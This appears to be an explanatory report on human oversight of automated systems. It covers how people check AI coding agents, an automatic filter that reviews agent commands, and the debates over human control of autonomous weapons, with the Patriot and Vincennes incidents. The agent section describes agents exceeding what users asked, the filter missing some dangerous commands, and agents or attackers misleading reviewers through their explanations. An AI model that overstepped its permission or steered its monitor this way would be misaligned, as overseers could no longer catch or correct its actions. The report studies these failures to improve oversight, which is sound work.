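When participants missed a silent error, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Skilled programmers caught more errors than beginners (57% against 17%), but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. With only 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, if experience with agents taught people when to step in, the more experienced participants should have caught more errors.

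Switching from approving each action to watching the agent work is reasonable when someone will check for mistakes later and can undo them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers and developers were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes about 8 that nobody can undo. Watching offers little protection against those, because a command can delete a folder or send an email before the person has finished reading it. Irreversible actions therefore still need approval, and a person is more likely to read 8 approval prompts carefully than 1,000.

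### Remedies for weak checking

**Planted errors.** The bank could include some cases that the tool got wrong among the past cases it adds to the officer's work. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that this could help, but only briefly. Participants caught half of the silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that the bank would have to plant errors often. Participants also did better after seeing their first-round results, though by then they had also had more practice.

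Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. The bank could reduce this problem by telling the officer that it plants errors and identifying each one afterwards, so that she does not blame the tool. It must also make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real applicant. The bank can also use planted errors to measure how well she checks. If she catches 50 of 100, the bank can be fairly confident that her true rate for errors like those is between 40% and 60%.

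Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that forcing people to wait would help them find errors, because finding and fixing an error itself takes time. When they found errors, participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who used keystrokes to measure effort could therefore easily misjudge who was working hard.

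An agent's own explanations may mislead whoever oversees it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that reviews an agent's commands in place of a person. The engineers hid the agent's messages from this program so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision. When they included those messages and the results of the agent's actions, the program did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises a similar concern that attackers might mislead human reviewers with harmless-looking summaries.

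It may help more to show the reviewer what an action would change. In the developer survey, respondents who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to look at comparisons.

An agent can draw attention to doubtful cases by stopping to ask. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Such questions help people catch only the errors the agent suspects, and they may make its confident errors harder to catch if people assume that all is well whenever it doesn't ask.

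Vigilance falls with time, so rotating reviewers should help them catch more, but they could still miss most dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only about 17% of them even early in a session. Each replacement also has to learn what the agent has been doing, much like the operators who arrived early to get a feel for the plant. Rotation probably suits separate cases, such as loan applications, better than one long task.

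**Reviewing only risky cases.** In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic filter the default in Claude Code. The filter allows routine actions and blocks those that look dangerous, and the agent then usually tries a safer approach. The filter would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw but, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, would have let through the other 11%.

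Other tests are less favourable. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the filter missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going too far, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the filter detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because the filter did not check some changes to files.

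A company could use such a filter to choose which actions a person reviews. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the filter performs as it did in that earlier evaluation. It would flag about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 of the safe ones. About one in six of the 48 flagged actions would be dangerous, which would help the reviewer because people are bad at watching for rare events. But she would never see the other two dangerous actions, and she might trust the filter as uncritically as she once trusted the agent. Someone would still have to check a random sample of the actions the filter doesn't flag.

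The user could also write the rules in advance, for instance by requiring approval before an agent spends money or deletes anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission granted in advance may not fit a later situation. For high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

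## How states define human control over weapons

Governments have argued about human control over weapons in more detail than about control over almost any other machine. One reason is that nobody can undo the deaths when a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle, whereas a folder that an AI agent deletes by mistake can often be restored from a backup.

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, provides another reason. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. It also forbids attacks when the civilian harm attackers expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate, a rule called proportionality. Software may come to recognise a tank more reliably than a tired soldier does, but proportionality is harder to program. There is no agreed scale for weighing a destroyed radar against three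 dead farmers, and the radar's value depends on the rest of the campaign.

Human control also matters because a person, such as a commander, must answer for an unlawful attack, and a court cannot try a weapon. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of UN talks that year, Panama's delegate argues that states need human control partly to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime.

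Existing law does not settle how closely a person must be involved in each attack. According to McFarland, it contains almost no rules on the relationship required between people and the weapons they operate. Diplomats have discussed the question since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts.

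### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it called on states to require such control over every individual attack. The group takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful.

The word "meaningful" is there to exclude someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. She is in the loop, but she has no basis for deciding whether the weapon should fire. In a memorandum to diplomats later in 2013, Article 36 proposed that control has three elements:

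- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects, and why the system has suggested a particular target.
- An operator takes a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

The words "individual attack" matter as much as "meaningful". A commander who released fifty drones over a province for a week could call the whole operation one attack and approve it once. Any requirement for control over attacks therefore needs to limit how much a single approval can cover.

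Campaigners have not insisted on the exact phrase "meaningful human control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, but was willing to use the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control" because it cared more about the substance than the wording. The phrase's flexibility has helped it spread, but two governments can also endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about whether a particular weapon is under it.

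### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the theory of guidance control to autonomous systems and proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. "Tracing" means that someone can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. By "system" they mean the people and procedures as well as the machine.

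Israel's Harpy drone is a useful test for definitions of human control. It flies to an area, circles while it searches for radar signals, and dives into a radar it detects without anyone having to approve the dive.

Suppose a commander launches a Harpy drone to destroy air-defence radars before a raid. Her reason for attacking is that the radars endanger her pilots, but she would also have a reason not to attack if, for example, an ambulance were parked next to one. The drone responds to the radar signal but cannot detect the ambulance, so by itself it tracks only her reason for attacking.

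The commander can compensate for some of this by choosing where and when to use the drone. If the target is a warship on the open sea, she can be fairly sure that no ambulances are nearby, so the drone and her plan together track her reasons well. They do not track her reasons well over a town, and the problem grows with time. Suppose that civilians stop beside the radar at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that none has stopped there since she last checked is about 97% after ten minutes, but only about 55% after three hours.

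Tracing depends on what each person knows. An engineer may know that the drone cannot detect bystanders but know nothing about the town. The commander may know the town but believe that the drone checks for bystanders. Together they have the knowledge they need, but neither meets the condition alone. In this case, training the commander in the drone's limits would solve the problem.

Neither condition requires that anyone be able to stop the drone. A Harpy that nobody can recall could be under meaningful human control at sea, while a Phalanx gun with a supervisor and a working abort button might not be if nobody on the ship understands when it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. These conditions are a better test than asking only whether someone has a button. But both are matters of degree, and without a threshold an army could always claim that its weapon tracks enough of its commander's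 reasons.

### The American directive

The main American policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, avoids the word "control". Issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal review, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy.

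A person can exercise judgement long before a weapon fires, for instance when deciding which weapon to use, where, and for how long. The directive therefore allows the Pentagon to develop and use weapons that select and attack targets without a human in the loop, although many of these need extra approval from senior officials.

American diplomats emphasise that the United States deliberately set no single threshold for "appropriate" human judgement. The right level may vary between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* gives the example of a system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area, which may need less human input in real time than a loitering weapon in a city. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes the standard difficult for outsiders to enforce. If a weapon killed a family by mistake, the Pentagon could acknowledge the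 mistake and still maintain that the level of judgement had been appropriate.

The United States has sometimes accepted the word "control". In 2022 it was one of 70 countries behind a joint statement on the need for people to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. But at a UN session in March 2026, American delegates rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

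### American policy in 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, disagreed over who decides how much human control is enough. The Pentagon used Anthropic's AI tools on its classified networks, and the company wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, the news agency AP reported. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

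Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company held that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to Bloomberg News. More reliable technology would remove the first objection but not the second. The Pentagon's defenders could reply that elected governments are supposed to decide how armies fight, and that Anthropic's terms would have given a private supplier part of that power.

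OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon referred to existing policy requirements for human control, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so the value of such a reference depends on whether it fixes the policy as it stood at signing.

In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on targeting, the process by which the armed forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg News revealed in June after reviewing the document. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, with a human initiating actions. It envisages a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

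The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tools they use. A commander could therefore be responsible for attacks that an AI system initiated and a subordinate only monitored. Monitoring is also the task people do worst, if Bainbridge was right that attention fades quickly when little happens.

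A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice, while the doctrine's passage on AI initiating actions is about the future, so the two do not contradict each other. The assurance about a human in the loop depends on which decisions the Pentagon counts as critical.

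In June, Trump issued a memorandum directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a new directive on autonomous weapons that takes account of AI's rapid progress. That deadline passed in September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the directive. If it has not, "appropriate levels of human judgment" remains the American standard.

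The Pentagon also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces. Hegseth announced the plans on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command is due to reach its first stage of readiness by October 2027.

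### The UN text of September 2026

The UN expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. It adopted its non-binding final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair said at a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The talks actually ran into the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". The UN's disarmament office lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

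The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system depends on what a system can do. Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated that the designer's purpose and the system's primary function do not matter, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. The chair also explained that soldiers who pick out a particular column of tanks and send a weapon to attack it have chosen the targets themselves, whereas a weapon sent to attack any tanks it finds selects its own targets and falls within the definition.

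The report's key phrase is "control and human judgment". The draft at the start of the group's final week had "human judgment and control", and delegates argued at length over the reversal. Israel's delegate said that the original order could lead people to read the phrase as a demand for ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission or activate a weapon. The British delegate supported the change because armed forces control their weapons in many ways, some of which apply to people and some to equipment. The delegate argued that it is critical for humans to make the judgements that the law requires.

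Pakistan's delegate objected that the new word order attaches "human" only to judgement, so readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway was also sceptical, and considered even the original phrase a major concession. Canada, Greece and Panama also preferred the original but were willing to accept the change.

A more important disagreement concerned control of the weapon after a commander has made her judgement. The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the expected effects that the attack would comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that a commander could satisfy this rule by making the determination in good faith, even if she could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. The American phrase "good faith human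 judgement and care" requires care but not capacity.

Ireland proposed that people must also retain the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which he or she said would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway took the proposal to mean that if the law requires someone to make a judgement at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. Norway added that the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

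Singapore and Norway both seem to be right, but about different weapons. An air-defence gun may fight for only a few seconds, so the judgement its crew made when they switched it on will usually still hold. That judgement would be less likely to hold if they left the gun in automatic mode for a week. The same is true of a commander's judgement when a Harpy has been circling a town for three hours. If she learned that an ambulance had arrived, she would need some way to call off the attack.

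The two sides' positions were closer than their argument over wording made them seem. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, held that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but agreed that it does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. On this view, a commander can have control by limiting where a weapon goes and what it may hit, even if she cannot steer it.

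Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, lists the measures in the draft that could provide this kind of control:

- a responsible chain of command oversees the weapon
- its users limit the types of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of engagements
- only a human can change its target and mission parameters
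- someone can deactivate or neutralise it

The chair's revision dropped the limit on the number of engagements, and Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The limit is useful because software repeats its mistakes. Suppose a drone that can attack 20 vehicles misidentifies buses as troop carriers. An operator who must authorise every fourth attack could discover the mistake after three buses had been hit, whereas an operator who authorised all 20 at the start might not discover it until the drone had finished.

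Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Israel wanted to introduce them with the words "can include, where appropriate" and thought an army might need only some of them in a given situation. The ICRC considered all of them necessary and pointed out that they were already very general, since they set no maximum area or duration.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that weakened the final text of the UN talks. The changes removed references to ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also reported that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement.

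The loss of predictability and reliability is probably the most serious of these changes. If a commander can make her judgement before launch and need not be able to intervene afterwards, that judgement depends on how well she can foresee what the weapon will do. The less control she keeps, the more she has to trust the weapon, and predictability and reliability are two of the main qualities that would make her trust reasonable. The chair's summary suggests that the report keeps part of this idea by requiring that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

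| Formula | What it asks of people | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" (Article 36, 2013) | Enough information to judge each attack, a positive action to start it, and accountability for the result | How much information is enough, and how much one approval can cover |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023) | Judgement over the use of force, to a degree that suits the weapon and the mission | What counts as appropriate, and who decides |
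| "Control and human judgment" (UN expert group, 2026) | Judgement and some form of control, so that the use of the weapon complies with the law | Whether people must be able to act on their judgement after launch |

States agreed on the phrase but disagreed on its consequences. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding agreement. Austria, which also joined the consensus, told the later meeting that the text should now become the basis for negotiating one.

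### The November conference

The expert group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. These conferences take place only every five years. In a joint appeal the week before, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked states to agree to one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. In October, 163 states had already backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots.

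The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are due to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, Anews reported. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

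The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described the mandate as a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it called a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

Supporters of a treaty could also take the issue to the General Assembly, where one country cannot block a vote. Russia argues that moving discussion of these weapons to any other forum would be counterproductive. A treaty from the General Assembly would bind only the states that joined it, which might not include Russia or the United States.

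### Should new rules be binding?

Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons argue that existing law specifies too little. It prohibits excessive harm to civilians but doesn't specify how long a commander may leave a weapon searching for targets, or whether she must be able to recall it. Governments may answer these questions very differently, and Austria warned that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Supporters also consider the matter urgent because armies are already deploying these weapons, and governments may find it harder to agree on rules once their armies depend on the weapons.

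The ICRC wants two specific rules as well as general requirements for control. One of these, proposed in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violating the law, partly because they might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire them.

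The ICRC's other proposal would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Many other objects are lawful targets only temporarily. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries troops, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon reaches it. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object during an attack.

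Governments that oppose new binding rules still accept human responsibility for weapons. The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters most, in distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that commanders, operators and officials remain accountable whatever the machine does. It also argues that a fixed standard would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law but wants each state to choose its own form of control. It opposes any additional restrictions on autonomous weapons and says they could reduce the harm of war.

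The objection to a single fixed standard is convincing if the standard requires someone to approve every shot, because a ship's defences would then be useless against fast missiles. The objection is weaker against the measures in the UN draft, which set no maximum area, duration or number of attacks. A rule can be binding even when what it requires depends on circumstances, as with the existing rule of proportionality.

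The argument about ruthless enemies is harder to answer. An army that limited its drones to two hours of searching might lose to one that let them search all day. Armies have accepted limits on other weapons, but those limits are often easier to check. An inspector can identify a blinding laser by examining it, whereas two drones that look identical may differ only in their software or in the orders of the people who launched them. Public information about an attack often does not show how much humans were involved.

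This difficulty is also a reason not to rely on national policy, because outsiders can't check whether an army follows its own directive. *Human Responsibility Retained* takes the American case for flexibility seriously but concludes that the standard may become largely a formality without stronger safeguards, such as minimum procedures for reviewing targets. It cites reports from Gaza that Israeli operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each target an AI system proposed.

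Under the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, investigators would still have to establish that a weapon had selected a person by itself, but they would not have to decide whether a commander had exercised appropriate judgement or meaningful control. The experts' draft did not contain this ban going into their final week. After the November conference, the ICRC again urged states to adopt one, Anews reported.

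## What military experience shows about trust and control

Soldiers will have to work with autonomous weapons whatever governments agree about them. Armed forces have operated highly automated weapons since the 1980s, and investigators have examined some of the worst failures in detail. Their reports describe what the people overseeing these weapons did in combat, which laboratory studies cannot observe.

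### Why armed forces speak of trust

Armies talk about trust mainly because a weapon is useless if nobody is willing to use it. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Pentagon, studied how to bring more autonomous systems into service and concluded that success depended on trust. An operator has to be willing to use the system, and a commander, who must answer for the result, has to be willing to send it on a mission. The board said designers, testers, lawmakers and the public also need to trust it.

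In the board's view, a system is trustworthy only if people can oversee it. They should be able to see whether it is still working within its competence, predict what it will do next, and correct or stop it in time. The system should also keep an understandable record of the reasons for its actions. A commander needs that record to explain a mistaken strike, although it comes too late to prevent one.

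Public acceptance of autonomous weapons depends on more than their reliability. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), a review from King's College London, cites a poll in which 56% of people in Britain opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Their most common reasons were moral objections and a lack of accountability, followed by fear of technical failure. Greater reliability would address only the last of these. In an American survey, opposition fell by nearly 20 percentage points when respondents considered that adversaries might develop such weapons too. That possibility gave people more reason to want the weapons without making them more trustworthy.

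Researchers know less about the soldiers who would use these weapons. The main exception Krause found was a survey of Australian officer cadets and midshipmen. Worries about safety and accurate targeting lowered their trust, while the prospect of saving money made little difference.

*Trusting technology to wage war* examines British, American and Australian defence documents and argues that their focus on trustworthy technology pushes aside the political question of whom armies will use it against, and why. That question matters because a weapon can work as its commander expects and still serve a bad purpose.

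In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) think that armies put too much faith in control. They argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer enough, because AI will influence many military decisions long before anyone fires. They also think more oversight of the technology itself will not prevent people from misusing it, by accident or on purpose. They want armies to build trust in the AI's purpose, its data, how it processes the data, its outputs, and the organisation around it. If trust in any one of these is zero, they treat overall trust as zero. For example, a commander who thinks highly of a program has no reason to rely on it if the enemy has fed it false data.

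When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing. The army helped restore it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen machine-packed parachute. The soldiers still couldn't inspect the packing, but they knew the supervisor had a strong reason to make sure it was done properly. This remedy is harder to apply to weapons, because the person who approves a strike is rarely at risk from it.

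Balis and O'Neill are clearly right about deliberate misuse, since an overseer may share the bad purpose. Their claim is less obvious for honest mistakes, which oversight is meant to catch.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Like the Phalanx gun, it can run with an operator in the loop (semi-automatic mode) or on the loop (automatic mode). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

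The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to take part in each step of the response. Hawley believes the Army was too pleased with the Patriot after the war and trusted its automatic mode too much. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but could not persuade the people responsible for the system and its training.

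During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew thought they were under attack. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, they had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

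The crew saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, not a picture of the aircraft, as MIT Technology Review explained. The Patriot also sends aircraft a coded request to identify themselves as friendly, but the Tornado's equipment for answering had failed, as the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament. The screen indicated a missile, and the crew received no friendly reply to contradict it.

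American and British investigators emphasised different causes. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report wrote that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty equipment and said the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry focused more on the procedures and found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too loose for the threat from Iraq, and that the rules of engagement did too little to protect friendly aircraft. The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

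Crews had also lost some of the skills that might have made them suspicious. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that for 12 years it had trained Patriot control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had faded, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

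After the Tornado incident, commanders tried to restore human control over Patriot launches. Units kept the Patriot in automatic mode but left their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready.

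Hawley says that this officer only wanted to prepare to fire. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The launcher procedure put a human in the loop, but the officer thought he was taking a different action. An overseer has to know both what the machine is doing and what her own commands will do.

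An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The case resembles Elish's moral crumple zones. The officer could have intervened, but the Army had taught its crews to trust the Patriot and, since 1991, had given them less training and staffed the system with less experienced people.

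The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three broader problems. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as many exercises had already shown. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". And the Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the sky over Iraq, which was full of friendly aircraft.

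The board's figures show how a system that rarely made mistakes could still be dangerous to trust. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots wrongly fired on two of them, or about one in 20,000. Patriots also engaged all nine of the Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, at least eight of them successfully. Two of their 11 engagements therefore destroyed friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, though this is a rough figure because there were so few engagements. A crew could watch thousands of friendly flights pass safely and conclude that the system was almost never wrong, but that experience was a poor guide to the much higher risk of error when the system reported a target.

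The board's solution was to give operators more involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful, arguing that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He also shares Bainbridge's doubts that anyone can stay alert for long. After 2003, the Army added oversight to the decision to fire and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

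Tighter control also created a risk. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule protected pilots but left the people the Patriots were defending more exposed, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask permission. Luckily, no more Iraqi missiles came after the rule was imposed.

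Balis and O'Neill point out that putting people back into the process after the Tornado incident did not prevent the second shooting. This is weaker evidence against oversight than it seems, because commanders improvised the change during a war and one of the officers using it misunderstood its effect. The episode does support their view that the organisation around a machine matters as much as the technical ability to stop it.

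### The USS Vincennes

Unlike the people in the Patriot cases, who acted on false information from a machine, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct information. The Vincennes, an American cruiser, was in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles towards them, but the captain decided whether to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship.

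Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship. One also reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly because he had picked up a signal from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The ship radioed warnings and received no reply. The captain fired just under four minutes after he first learned of the possible threat, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

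Fogarty concluded that stressed crew members had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit the attack they expected. The ship's large screens made this easier because they did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare several readings from a smaller display.

| Incident | What the machine reported | What people did | What might have prevented it |
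|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile (wrong) | The crew fired | Doubting the classification, or waiting |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile (wrong) | An officer made the launchers ready, not realising that they would fire | Knowing which mode the system was in |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code (right) | The crew reported a descending fighter, and the captain fired | Reading the data correctly |

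The captain of the Vincennes already had control, so more human control would not have saved the airliner. More suspicion of the machine would not have helped either. Teaching Navy crews to doubt their computers, the lesson of the later Patriot shootings, might have made such a mistake more likely. Crews need a way to tell, within a minute or two, when the machine is right.

Accidents like these are also a biased sample, because they leave out the errors that crews caught. Suppose that in 2003 the Patriots had been about to fire on 20 friendly aircraft and crews had stopped 18 of the attacks. The public would have heard about two shootings, the same number as if there had been only two such errors and the crews had stopped neither. But the crews would have caught 90% of the errors in the first case and none in the second. An accident inquiry can establish why people failed in a particular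 case, but not how often they fail.

Successful interventions seldom become public because there is no incident to report. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes one from Kirkuk, Iraq. In 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison was looking at a person rather than an icon on a screen, so his story is better evidence for human judgement at close range than for human supervision of a machine.

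### Experiments on trust in military AI

Unlike accident reports, experiments can measure what share of errors people catch, because the experimenter knows how many they had a chance to catch. There are few experiments on military AI. Cools and Maathuis (2024) selected 45 studies for *Trust or Bust*, a review of trustworthiness in autonomous weapons, and classed more than half as position papers and only three as surveys.

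In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser sounded also mattered.

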